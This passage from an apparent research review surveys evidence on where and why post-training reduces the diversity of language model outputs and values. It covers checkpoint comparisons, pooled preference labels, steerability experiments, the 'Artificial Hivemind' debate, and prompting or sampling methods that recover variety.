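If pooling preferences makes a model's answers less varied, the variety should fall at the stage of training that uses those preferences. Post-training usually starts with SFT, and preference labels enter only afterwards, through DPO or RLHF. Researchers can save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each stage and give every checkpoint the same prompts to see when the variety falls. They can also ask each checkpoint for a particular perspective, which helps to show whether the model can no longer give that perspective or just doesn't offer it unless asked.

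### Early comparisons

In a well-known 2023 study, Robert Kirk and colleagues compared models after SFT with models after RLHF. In summarisation, RLHF reduced variety both among summaries of the same text and across different texts. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that the same study found no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions, so RLHF can reduce variety but doesn't always. The comparison also couldn't isolate the effect of pooling, because RLHF combines merged labels with strong pressure to maximise a score, and that pressure would exist even if one person had supplied every label.

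Murthy, Ullman and Hu (*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, 2024) came closer to measuring variety in concepts. They gave language models two tasks that psychologists had already given to people. In one, participants pick the colour they most associate with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation", and later pick again. The other is the similarity task that Marti and colleagues used to count people's concepts of animals and politicians.

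The researchers had to use a model to simulate a population. They either raised the temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random, or put different text before each question. Some of this text described an invented person's race, gender, home town, age and job. For comparison, they also used unrelated Wikipedia sentences and scrambled versions of them. They simulated 150 people for the colour task, which covered 199 words, and 1,800 for the similarity task.

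Asking each person for two colours helps to distinguish differences between people's concepts from indecision, as repeated questions did for Marti and colleagues. If everyone wavered between gold and red for "fame", one person's two answers would differ as often as two people's answers do. The diversity score in the colour task therefore measures how much more answers vary across the population than within individuals. People scored 15.82, and every model scored much lower.

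For the similarity task, a clustering method estimated the probability that a group held more than one concept of a word. Among people, the probability averaged 0.69 for politicians and 0.43 for animals. Most models scored well below people, but a few without preference training reached the human level. The simulated people disagreed at least as often as real people do, but their answers rarely formed clusters, so most of the disagreement was probably noise.

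Murthy and colleagues measured the effect of preference training by comparing five pairs of seven-billion-parameter models. Both models in a pair came from the same base model, but only one had been trained on preferences. Preference training lowered the colour score by about 0.5 points on average and the probability of multiple concepts by about 0.08, though the Gemma pair was an exception in some conditions. The effect on colours is small compared with the human score of 15.82. Models without preference training also fell far short of that score, so preference training can't explain most of the gap.

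Four of the five preference-trained models learned from AI feedback. The fifth, Llama-2-Chat, learned from human preferences, but the researchers excluded its partner for giving too many invalid answers. Every complete pair therefore tested AI feedback, so disagreement among human annotators can't have directly caused the drop. Human preferences may have influenced it indirectly, since developers commonly train AI judges on them too. Some pairs also differed in more than preference training. For example, Mistral-Instruct and Zephyr share a base model, but their developers fine-tuned them separately, so different supervised fine-tuning data could account for part of the difference.

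### The stage at which variety disappears

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, avoided this problem by following one family of models through every stage. They used Olmo 3, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published its checkpoints and training data. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they generated 16 responses from each checkpoint. Their main measure of diversity is the average distance between the embeddings of each pair of responses, where an embedding is a list of numbers that represents a response's meaning. It is zero if all 16 responses have the same embedding.

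Olmo 3 has three lines of models, all trained from the same base model. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. They learned to do this in SFT, from about 2.3 million examples generated by two AI models. Instruct models answer directly, and their SFT data came from a wider range of sources. RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO and go straight to reinforcement learning. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage, averaged over the tasks.

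| Model line | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that variety collapses at SFT in the Think line and at DPO in the Instruct line. Instruct training started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint, where variety had already fallen to 38%. The Instruct line's own SFT raised it to 62%, which is still 38 points below the base model, and DPO then cut it by 23 points, the line's sharpest drop. The recovery during SFT suggests that answers from more sources can undo some narrowing, although retraining a collapsed model may itself have had an effect.

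SFT uses no preference labels, so pooled preferences can't be the only cause of narrowing. In Olmo 3, they may not be a direct cause. Its DPO data came mainly from a method that treats a stronger AI model's response as better than a weaker one's, along with some pairs that a GPT model judged. No panel of people judged these pairs, yet the Instruct line lost nearly a quarter of the base model's variety during DPO. Human preferences may still have had an indirect influence through the AI models that supplied the data, as they may have in the pairs that Murthy and colleagues tested.

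The RL-Zero models kept a median of 94% of the base model's variety, and at least 71% in every case. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning on human preferences would preserve as much. The RL-Zero runs mainly rewarded success at mathematics, code and following instructions, and when a program only checks whether an answer is correct, all correct answers earn the same reward. The models also improved much less than Think and Instruct. They solved 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct, and an AI judge rated their stories no better than the base model's. Some of their variety probably survived because training had changed them less.

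Losing variety isn't always harmful either. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, less than a tenth of the loss remained on one programming task, so almost all of it came from eliminating mistakes. But 83% remained on a task that tests whether a model follows precise instructions. In creative writing, the post-trained models' stories became much more alike in meaning while their vocabulary became more varied, yet the AI judge preferred them to the base model's stories more than 97% of the time.

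The Think line lost the most variety on questions that the researchers associate with a plurality of values, with losses of 78% on prompts from PRISM and 79% on TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA result is less worrying, because its questions are about common misconceptions and a good model should stop repeating them. Even on PRISM, an embedding mixes a reply's position with its topic and style, so an encouraging reply to the novelist and a frank one could have similar embeddings if both discussed the same chapters in the same format.

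A measure based on a contradiction classifier also supports this caution. On PRISM, Think models' responses still contradicted one another more than they agreed, while Instruct models' responses did not. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether the contradictions reflect different positions or incoherence. They also suppressed the Think models' written reasoning, which lowered accuracy but did not restore variety. This rules out the reasoning format as the cause but doesn't test whether the models could still take another position on request.

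Narrowing can begin at SFT even on tasks that don't involve values. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, prompted checkpoints of two open model families for random numbers and dice rolls, using 100 opening phrases that ranged from playful to formal. The numbers the base models gave most often depended heavily on the phrase. After SFT, the most common numbers were nearly the same whatever the phrase, and the models' answers resembled a pattern that one of the phrases had already produced in the base model. DPO and reinforcement learning mostly made the already common numbers more common.

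Samanta and colleagues searched 100 patterns for the closest match, so some resemblance was likely anyway. The loss of sensitivity to wording is more informative because it occurred when there was no disagreement to pool. If values behave like random numbers, supervised fine-tuning would select one of the base model's interpretations of kindness, and preference training would then strengthen it.

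*Value Drifts* (2025) offers some direct evidence that values behave this way. It reports that SFT largely sets the positions a model takes on value questions, and that these positions persist through later training. Ordinary preference data change them little, because the preferred and rejected responses usually express similar values. For example, if an annotator sees two encouraging replies to the novelist, the annotator's choice can't teach the model to be franker. When the researchers built artificial pairs with a wide gap in values, preference training did override what the model had learned in SFT. Preference labels can therefore reshape a model's values, but only if the responses being compared express different values.

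### Training towards one side

Dierking and colleagues gave their models that kind of strong signal. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions that GPT-4 wrote and student researchers reviewed. Each question offers two reasonable actions from opposite ends of one of six cultural-value dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism or accepting versus questioning authority. One question is whether to defend your view when you disagree with a team leader or defer to the leader's experience.

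For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end, for a total of twelve runs per model and method. They tested SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They held out about half of the questions for testing, including every question about work and family.

The tests measured three things:

- **The default** is how often the model favours the trained side when the prompt mentions no perspective.
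- **Steerability** is the share of questions on which the model follows an instruction to take either side. The model has to obey both instructions, so one that always chooses the trained side scores zero, even though it obeys half of them.
- **Recognition** is the share of questions on which the model can correctly match both answers to the perspectives they express.

SFT changed Llama's default almost at once. By the end of training, Llama chose the trained side on 100% of test questions, up from an average of 50%, while its steerability fell from 88% to 0.9%. The change was nearly as complete on questions about work and family, which training had not covered, so the model had learned to favour a value and not just particular answers.

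Pooled labels are rarely as one-sided as the training data in this experiment, so for RLHF, Dierking and colleagues also trained reward models on mixed labels. They flipped the preferred answer on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions, so that 75% or 55% of the labels still favored the trained side.

Random flips can imitate a minority with consistent views. Suppose that 45% of annotators always favour the other side and that each question goes to one randomly chosen annotator, as most of InstructGPT's comparisons did. Once the developer removes the annotators' names, the labels look just like randomly flipped ones.

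The table shows how often the model chose the trained side by default. Dierking and colleagues use the inverse of $\beta$, so their values are converted in the headings.

| Labels that favour the trained side | Strong penalty ($\beta=0.2$) | Weak penalty ($\beta=0.001$) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 92% |
| 75% | 58% | 93% |
| 55% | 47% | 70% |

Under the weak penalty, a 75% majority had about the same effect as unanimity, since the difference between 92% and 93% is not meaningful with only one run per configuration. A 55% majority also changed the default, but much less. Under the strong penalty, models mostly kept their original defaults.

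The reward models help to explain the 70%. With a 55% majority, they scored the two answers almost equally, with a typical gap of 0.01 or less. By the formula for how training amplifies a preference, even a gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, at $\beta=0.001$. The result therefore depends on which answer scores slightly higher. Averaged over the twelve reward models, the majority's answer scored higher on about two-thirds of the test questions, close to the 70% on which the trained model favoured it.

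The minority's side survived on roughly a third of the questions, but only because each reward model had learned from about 240 noisy labels. With far more labels, the reward models would probably score the majority's answer higher on nearly every question. With a penalty this weak, a slight majority could then decide almost all of the model's defaults.

This is the best experimental evidence that a modest majority in merged labels can take over a model's default behaviour. It doesn't show that merged labels produce blandness, because every question had only two answers and neither was a compromise like M.

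### Lost or hidden

A model that no longer takes the other side on request may be unable to recognize that side's answer, or it may recognize the answer but fail to give it. The recognition test distinguishes between these possibilities. Llama's recognition fell from 76% to 11% as its steerability fell, and on most questions where steering failed, recognition also failed. Only a small share of the failures looked like refusals to give an answer the model could recognize.

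The models did much better when they answered in their own words, which suggests that training had not erased the other view. Another AI model rated how well each free-text answer followed the requested perspective, from 1 for the opposite view to 7 for full agreement, with 4 as neutral. When Dierking and colleagues asked Llama to argue against its training, its average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12. The same checkpoints almost never chose the requested answer in the multiple-choice test, but their prose still leaned towards it. A novelist who asked such a model for a blunt editor's verdict might therefore get a softened version.

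Much of the apparent loss may come from long training on a very narrow format. In the RLHF runs, free-text steerability fell as training went on, but a weaker penalty didn't make it fall further. The models with the strongest penalties ended up among the least steerable, even though their defaults had barely changed. Some RLHF models also began to produce malformed answers. This pattern looks more like general damage than the gradual removal of one perspective.

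The DPO runs on GPT-4.1 mini show that a model can have a one-sided default and remain steerable. The default shifted almost completely at every penalty strength. In the multiple-choice test, steerability stayed above 80% under the strongest penalty but fell below 25% under the weakest. Developers can therefore train a consistent default and still be able to steer the model to other perspectives, at least for choices as simple as these.

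Dierking and colleagues then tried to restore what SFT had removed. They trained the final Llama models only to match answers to perspectives, using the original training questions and both sides of each dimension. They didn't train the models to take either side.

| Llama 3.1 on multiple-choice test questions | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After retraining on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
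| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Can take either side when asked | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Most of the recovery took only a few updates, and it extended to topics the researchers had kept out of training. Free-text steerability also rose above its starting level, although 13% of the retrained models' answers were invalid and one of the twelve models gave hardly any valid answers. The default mostly stayed where one-sided training had put it. A developer could therefore repair steerability without reconsidering which reply should come first.

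A quick recovery suggests that the models still had much of what they needed, but retraining can also teach something new. In a smaller version of the experiment with questions from US opinion surveys, Llama could take either side on 46% of the political questions before any training, 31% after one-sided SFT and 66% after retraining. The retraining must have added something, since Llama ended up more steerable than it was at the start. The recognition prompts were also worded much like the steering prompts, which may have made it easier for steering to improve.

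Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, recovered variety without retraining. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and they reset some layers of post-trained models to their weights from before post-training. In three model families, this made stories, open-ended answers and reasoning considerably more varied while quality remained high. The layers left in their post-trained state could evidently support more variety than the finished models had shown. But this method requires the original weights, so it isn't available to a user who can only write prompts.

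### Setting the mix of perspectives in advance

Restoring steerability helps a novelist who knows what to ask for. To change what everyone else receives, Dierking and colleagues propose adding another penalty to the training objective. The developer chooses a target, $q$, which states how often each perspective should appear. Training then solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]-\gamma\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p_\pi\,\|\,q\big]$$

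where $p_\pi$ is the mix of perspectives in the model's responses and $\gamma$ is the price of departing from the target. Dierking and colleagues prove that enforcing a target in this way changes only how often each perspective appears. Among frank replies, for example, the model still prefers the ones that ordinary RLHF would have preferred.

If the choice is between E and F, and the replies within each group score alike, the solution is

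$$\frac{p(E)}{p(F)}=\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(E)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(F)}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\beta+\gamma}}\left(\frac{q(E)}{q(F)}\right)^{\frac{\gamma}{\beta+\gamma}}e^{(r(E)-r(F))/(\beta+\gamma)}$$

The new objective divides the gap between the scores by $\beta+\gamma$, where ordinary training divides it by $\beta$ alone, so the majority's advantage stays limited however small $\beta$ becomes. Suppose 60% of labels favour E, the reference model gives E and F equally often, and the target is also an even split. At $\beta=0.1$, ordinary training gives E 98% of the time. With $\gamma=1$, the new objective gives E 59% of the time, and this never rises above 60% as $\beta$ shrinks. A smaller $\gamma$ protects F less. With $\gamma=0.1$, E's share would approach 98% as $\beta$ shrinks.

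The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses AI judges. One judge decides whether a prompt raises the value in question. If it does, the model writes eight responses, and another judge places each on a seven-point scale between the two perspectives. The system keeps a running count of recent positions and rewards responses whose positions have appeared less often than in the target distribution.

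Dierking and colleagues tried this in two training runs. Each run rewarded one end of one value dimension and set a target for another. In the first, the probability of the rewarded end rose from 43% to 97%, while the divergence from the target on the other dimension fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67. Both targets gave no weight to the neutral middle of the scale, and neutral answers fell from 24% to 14% in the second run. A developer could use the same method to discourage unhelpful hedging.

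The practical version counts positions across all prompts, not within each one. A model could therefore encourage every novelist, be frank with everyone who submits a business plan, and still match a target of an even split. That may be acceptable if the two readings suit different situations, but novelists would get only encouragement. The experiments also don't show whether the method preserves steerability. Someone still has to choose the target, which could be an even split, the split among annotators or something else.

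### Fine-tuning that keeps variety

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found some evidence that using less SFT might reduce this narrowing. In their experiments, models trained on more SFT examples wrote less varied stories, as did models that fitted the SFT data more closely. They argue that a model learns from these examples how to answer well, which is the purpose of SFT, but also what to write about, which can restrict it to the limited range of subjects in the data.

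Their method tries to teach one without the other. Before post-training, the model is trained on documents that begin with short notes on the topic, the kind of text and the people in it, so it learns to write such notes. The SFT examples also include notes, but the model learns only from the answers, so how it chooses notes stays largely unchanged. When asked for a story, it first writes a note and then a story to match. Models trained this way lost up to six times less variety than models trained with ordinary SFT. On one story-writing test, a model with 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85% of the gap between ordinary SFT and the base model.

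*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports a seemingly opposite result, in which more SFT data made models as varied as people. The researchers fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. They measured how often two answers to the same question matched, then divided the model's rate by the human rate, so a ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people are. If 60% of people would send the novelist E and 40% would send F, two people chosen at random agree 52% of the time. A model that always sends E has a match rate of 100%, so its ratio is about 1.9.

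Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. With only a small amount of data, however, one model that had started close to the human level got worse, rising to 2.2 on one survey before it recovered. The ratio doesn't measure which answers are common, so a model that sent F 60% of the time and E 40% would score a perfect 1.

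The two studies are consistent if SFT brings the variety of a model's answers closer to that of its training data. Thousands of survey respondents give varied answers, while a set of model answers from a few sources may contain only one way of replying to each kind of prompt. This also fits the results for Olmo 3, whose answers became less varied when it imitated two AI models and partly recovered their variety when it imitated a broader mixture.

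The survey experiment is strong evidence that merging people's judgements isn't enough to make a model narrow. Its prompts named a demographic group, but within each group the researchers merged many people's answers without telling the model who had given which. The models became more varied because SFT trains them to match the frequencies in the data. If 40% of answers are frank, the model imitates them best by being frank 40% of the time. RLHF with a weak penalty would instead make the model give the more common answer, E, nearly every time, even with the same 60–40 split.

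Survey answers are much simpler than replies to a manuscript. A later round of preference training could also remove the variety again, as DPO did in the Instruct line. But for the novelist's question, a developer could collect replies from people in both camps, train the model to imitate them, and keep both readings of kindness in use without recording which camp wrote each reply.

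## Measurements of released models against human variety

Most people use chatbots whose developers don't publish their preference labels or checkpoints. Outsiders can still ask a released model the same question many times to see how much its answers vary, or compare its answers with what people say they want. These measurements describe the answers a novelist would get from the model after all of its training.

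### Fifty answers to one question

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known measurement of this kind. The researchers collected Infinity-Chat, a set of about 26,000 queries from real conversations with GPT-4 that have many good answers. More than half of the queries ask for creative writing, and about 15% ask for ideas. The researchers took 100 of them and generated 50 responses to each from more than 70 models, using settings that allow considerable randomness in word choice.

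The responses' embeddings were compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's 50 responses to a query was above 0.8. Responses to different queries had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. With min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% of pairs were still above 0.8.

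Different models also gave similar answers, with the average similarity between two models' responses ranging from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, though they come from one company and may share much of their training. The similarity of 0.81 between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o is more surprising, because they come from different companies, one Chinese and one American.

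The paper's main illustration uses a request for a metaphor about time. The researchers reduced the embeddings of 1,250 responses from 25 models to two dimensions and plotted them. Most fell in a large cluster around "time is a river", and a smaller cluster formed around "time is a weaver".

### One dominant metaphor

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) challenged this work in detail in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. They asked 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for metaphors about time and eleven other topics. They also reanalysed responses that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them from 43 of the original models.

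In the new data, a two-dimensional plot captured only 25% to 41% of the variation between embeddings. Three clustering methods applied to fuller versions of the embeddings found from 4 to 52 clusters per topic, depending on the method and its settings. These counts vary too widely to show much about the number of ideas, except that two is too few. The researchers therefore had a language model read each response about time and record what time was compared to.

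Of the 750 responses, 80.5% mentioned a river, 18.4% a sculptor, 16.4% a pickpocket and 13.6% a weaver. Another 33 comparisons were rarer. The percentages add up to more than 100 because 132 responses offered several metaphors. Of the original models' responses, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving.

This corrects the original description, but the models' answers still show little variety. Of the 617 responses that gave a single metaphor, 85% used the river. Schaeffer and colleagues summarised the variety as an effective number of metaphors, $e^{H}$, where $H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$ and $p_i$ is the share of metaphor $i$. Two equally common metaphors would give 2, and these responses gave 1.86. Most of the rare metaphors appeared only in lists of several, which came mainly from five of the 15 models. The researchers accept that the answers are concentrated on one metaphor,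 but add that time was among the least varied of their twelve topics, so the results for time overstate how repetitive models are in general.

Their objection to the 0.8 threshold matters more for value concepts. Any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they will look more alike than answers to different questions. A fairer comparison uses answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as one metaphor about a river and one about a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas. So a score above 0.8 doesn't show that two replies to the novelist express the same reading of kindness.

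Some of the similarity remains unexplained, as Schaeffer and colleagues concede. Even under min-p sampling, the original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also found almost the same average similarity, 0.805, in the 15 models they tested. These included Claude Opus 4.6 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, so there is little sign that newer models had fixed the problem. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish an artificial hivemind, but they don't claim that there isn't one.

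The largest gap is the lack of a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a thousand people might also choose that comparison most of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Murthy and colleagues did have human data for their tests of colours and concepts, and the models in those tests were clearly less varied than people.

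The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious than the one its critics quote. Jiang and colleagues had written that the metaphors formed "just two primary clusters", but the caption now describes two visually prominent regions in a two-dimensional plot. They also state that responses to different queries are not a matched baseline. They had called for solutions in model training, but now describe training as one component alongside changes to how people sample from models.

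Even a good human baseline wouldn't show that pooling caused the similarity. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open and list pretraining data, alignment and contamination with other models' output among the possibilities. Pooling alone is unlikely to explain the similarity between companies' models, because each company recruits its own annotators. If most of one company's annotators preferred encouragement and most of another's preferred frankness, following the majority would give their chatbots different defaults. Convergence suggests a shared influence, such as the same web text, training data generated by the same AI models, or tastes that most annotators share. Typicality bias is one such taste. Another could be an interpretation of kindness that most annotators at every company favor, so pooling may still contribute.

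Similarity scores also can't show whether a model's answers reflect the majority view or a bland compromise. A model that always encourages novelists and one that always hedges would both score close to 1.

### Scoring replies that divide people

Jiang and colleagues also tested how well models judge responses that people disagree about. For 50 of the queries, 25 people rated each of 15 responses from 1 to 5. The researchers also collected preferences between pairs of responses, again from 25 people per pair. They compared these judgements with the scores of six leading reward models and four AI judges, and with the probabilities that 56 language models assigned to each response.

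The scores tracked people's average ratings less closely when annotators disagreed, and also when the responses were of similar average quality. This finding bears more directly on value concepts than the repeated metaphors do. Few people have a conviction that time is a weaver, and a chatbot that calls it a river instead does them no wrong. But if a reward model scores disputed replies badly, a minority reading could disappear.

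Training can greatly amplify a small scoring error. If people rate the encouraging reply E and the frank reply F equally on average, but a reward model accidentally scores E 0.3 points higher, training at $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the odds of E over F by about 20.

However, part of the drop in agreement would be expected from any imperfect scorer, because correlation falls when the average ratings are less spread out. If a reward model's errors vary as much as the average ratings do, its correlation with those ratings would be about 0.71. Among responses whose average ratings were half as spread out, the correlation would be about 0.45 with no change in the errors. The average ratings of the most disputed responses are probably less spread out too, because individual ratings scattered from 1 to 5 tend to average near 3.

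The average is also a poor standard for disputed replies. If 13 people rate F at 5 and 12 rate it at 1, it averages 3.08, almost the same as M, a hedged reply that everyone rates at 3. A reward model could match both averages without distinguishing the reply that divides people from the one that leaves them indifferent. Jiang and colleagues chose the average to test whether models give similar scores to different responses that are equally good. That is a reasonable test, but it doesn't show whose reading a reward model has learned. Since the queries were mostly creative, much of the disagreement may have been about humour or style.

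### Values in everyday replies

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the values of models and people. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose among four replies in a local language.

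The researchers had selected three of the four replies to express one end of a value dimension, the opposite end and a balance between them. The fourth was Llama 3.3's default reply. Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise personal autonomy. For someone struggling with a loss, for example, a traditional reply might suggest turning to their faith for support, while a secular one might say that healing takes time.

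In every country, people's preferences covered all four combinations of traditional or secular values with survival or self-expression values, although scores were most common near the balanced middle. Twenty-one models then answered the same prompts, and GPT-4o judged where each answer fell relative to the balanced reply. In English, almost every model's scores combined secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people's scores fell in or beyond the region the models occupied. The models' lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models shifted towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

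These models favoured one side, and most people's preferences lay elsewhere. If pooling had produced bland averages, we would expect the models to be near the centre of public opinion. A vote among the public would probably not have produced this default either. A vote among the annotators recruited by companies might have, since they may not resemble the public, but pretraining text or written principles could have had the same effect.

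Each person's score averages their choices, so someone who prefers a religious reply to one prompt and a secular reply to another can score in the middle without choosing the balanced option. The scores therefore don't show that most people want hedged replies. The main analysis also excluded cases where people chose Llama's default reply, which may make people look further from the models than they are. The automated judge is a smaller concern, because it correctly classified 80% to 91% of the labelled replies, depending on the language and dimension.

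### Readings that never reach the annotators

Annotators can choose only among the responses they are shown, which are usually written by language models. If an annotator believes that frankness is kind but sees four encouraging replies, they can only pick the best-written one. The label then records a preference about style, and the annotator's view of kindness is missing from the data before anyone pools the labels.

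Zhang and colleagues found that when models independently generated four responses to an everyday prompt, the set included at least one traditional response only 15% of the time on average, and at least one that favoured survival values 30% of the time.

Repeated training could make the problem worse. Suppose a model gives the frank reply 20% of the time and the encouraging reply otherwise. A set of four responses then includes at least one frank reply 59% of the time. Training at $\beta=0.1$ on labels that favour encouragement 60–40 reduces the frank reply's share to about 0.4%. If the developer uses that model to generate new sets of four, fewer than one in fifty will include a frank reply. Some annotators would still prefer frankness, but their labels would rarely show it because they would rarely see a frank reply to choose.

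Zhang and colleagues then tested whether models could learn values from such data. They used prompts from PRISM, whose annotators come from many countries, and had GPT-4o choose the response that best expressed a particular value. They trained Llama models on these choices with SFT, DPO and a form of reinforcement learning, and also tried putting ten chosen responses in a prompt. GPT-4o then judged whether the adapted model expressed the value better than the original.

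When the candidate responses were sampled independently, the fine-tuned models won only about half of these comparisons, no better than chance, even with PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 different models. The training failed because the candidates differed too little, which is also how *Value Drifts* explains why ordinary preference data barely change a model's values. Merging conflicting labels can't have caused the failure, because every label in a training set followed the same value.

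As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response in a set makes similar ones less likely to appear. They asked a single model to write four responses together and to make them represent diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented response rose from 30% to 53%, although the prompt named neither value. Models fine-tuned on the new sets won roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons with the original. One model prompted this way supplied more useful candidates than 21 models sampled independently.

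GPT-4o both chose the training responses and judged the results, so the win rates measure how well a model learned GPT-4o's idea of each value. They are suitable for comparing candidate sets, but they don't show that religious people would recognise their own values in the replies. A model asked for diverse values may also write caricatures. If its frank reply to the novelist were merely rude, annotators who favour frankness might reject it, and the labels would understate their support for frankness.

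The researchers used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. It records which annotator made each choice and, for 44% of comparisons, the annotator's reasons. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the typical annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. Researchers could use the dataset to look for people who apply the same reading across many prompts. But better candidates only make disagreement visible, and a developer who merged these labels into one score and trained a model hard to maximize it could still eliminate the minority's reading.

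### Recovering variety by prompting

The success of a single instruction suggests that the models could already express values missing from their default responses. Researchers have found something similar in creative writing. *Verbalized Sampling*, the paper that attributes narrowing to typicality bias, proposes asking a model for several responses and the probability of each. The reasoning is that a request for one joke about coffee favors the most typical joke, while a typical list of jokes contains several different ones.

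This method made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time. The researchers also measured the diversity of poems by Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, over the course of its training. The base model scored 45.4%. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With the new prompt, it stayed near 30% throughout, so after DPO the model kept about 67% of the base model's diversity instead of 24%.

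Much of the gain may come from asking for several responses, whether or not the prompt also asks for probabilities. The paper includes human ratings of pairs of outputs, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One response at a time | A list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

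Asking for a plain list produced nearly all of the improvement for jokes, but most of the improvement for poems and stories appeared only when the prompt also asked for probabilities.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all possible answers. Each score was the total quality of a model's distinct answers divided by the highest total it could have reached, so repeats added nothing. On simple questions, such as naming a country in North America, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities with the plain request and 78% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. For a Llama model with eight billion parameters, the figures were 92% and 89%. With 200 answers to open-ended questions, GPT-4o scored 25% with the plain request and 18% with verbalized sampling, while Llama scored about 26% with both.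 Stating probabilities therefore seems to add little when a model can list many answers, and it may even lower the score.

When Liu and colleagues asked 18 models for all the answers at once instead of one at a time, the number of distinct answers among 50 roughly doubled, from 14 to 28, but the average quality score fell from 4.9 to 3.7. Answers became shorter, and those later in a list were worse. A novelist who asked for every possible verdict on her book might get a dozen brief ones, none of which engaged closely with it.

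Prompts can also spread a model's answers more evenly without producing more ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. Among the responses that their labelling model could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not reliably increase, and more responses were too unclear to classify.

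Still, when a different request brings back an alternative, training has hidden that alternative, not erased it. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined why repeating a question so rarely uncovers hidden alternatives. GPT-5.5, for example, kept answering "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. A language model writes one token at a time, and the researchers checked which possible next tokens could lead to a sensible answer. Many good options had very low probabilities and were mixed in with bad ones, so raising the temperature makes both good answers and nonsense more likely.

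In one test, Banayeeanzade and colleagues restricted the first two tokens to options they had identified as good, then let the model continue normally. The diversity of its answers rose to 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best standard sampling method and 0.25 with no filtering. Losses also multiply over a long answer. If a sampling method misses half of the good continuations at each of ten points, it can reach only one in 1,024 of the possible good answers. The researchers found these problems across 14 models but do not identify which stage of training causes them.

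Prompting doesn't recover all of a model's variety. Zhang and colleagues reset some layers of post-trained models to their earlier weights and found that this increased variety on open-ended questions, even when they also used verbalized sampling. So the models were capable of more variety than the prompt alone produced. The third of Tulu's diversity that prompting did not recover may also still be in the model, or it may be lost. Some of it may not be worth recovering, because a base model's poems vary partly through incoherence.

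The evidence from jokes and poems doesn't prove that a model can still give a frank verdict at full strength. Dierking and colleagues found that a model trained towards one side could argue for the other, but less forcefully than before. The sets of four responses in the Community Alignment study are more relevant because they show that asking a model in general terms for diverse values can bring out positions it seldom takes by default.

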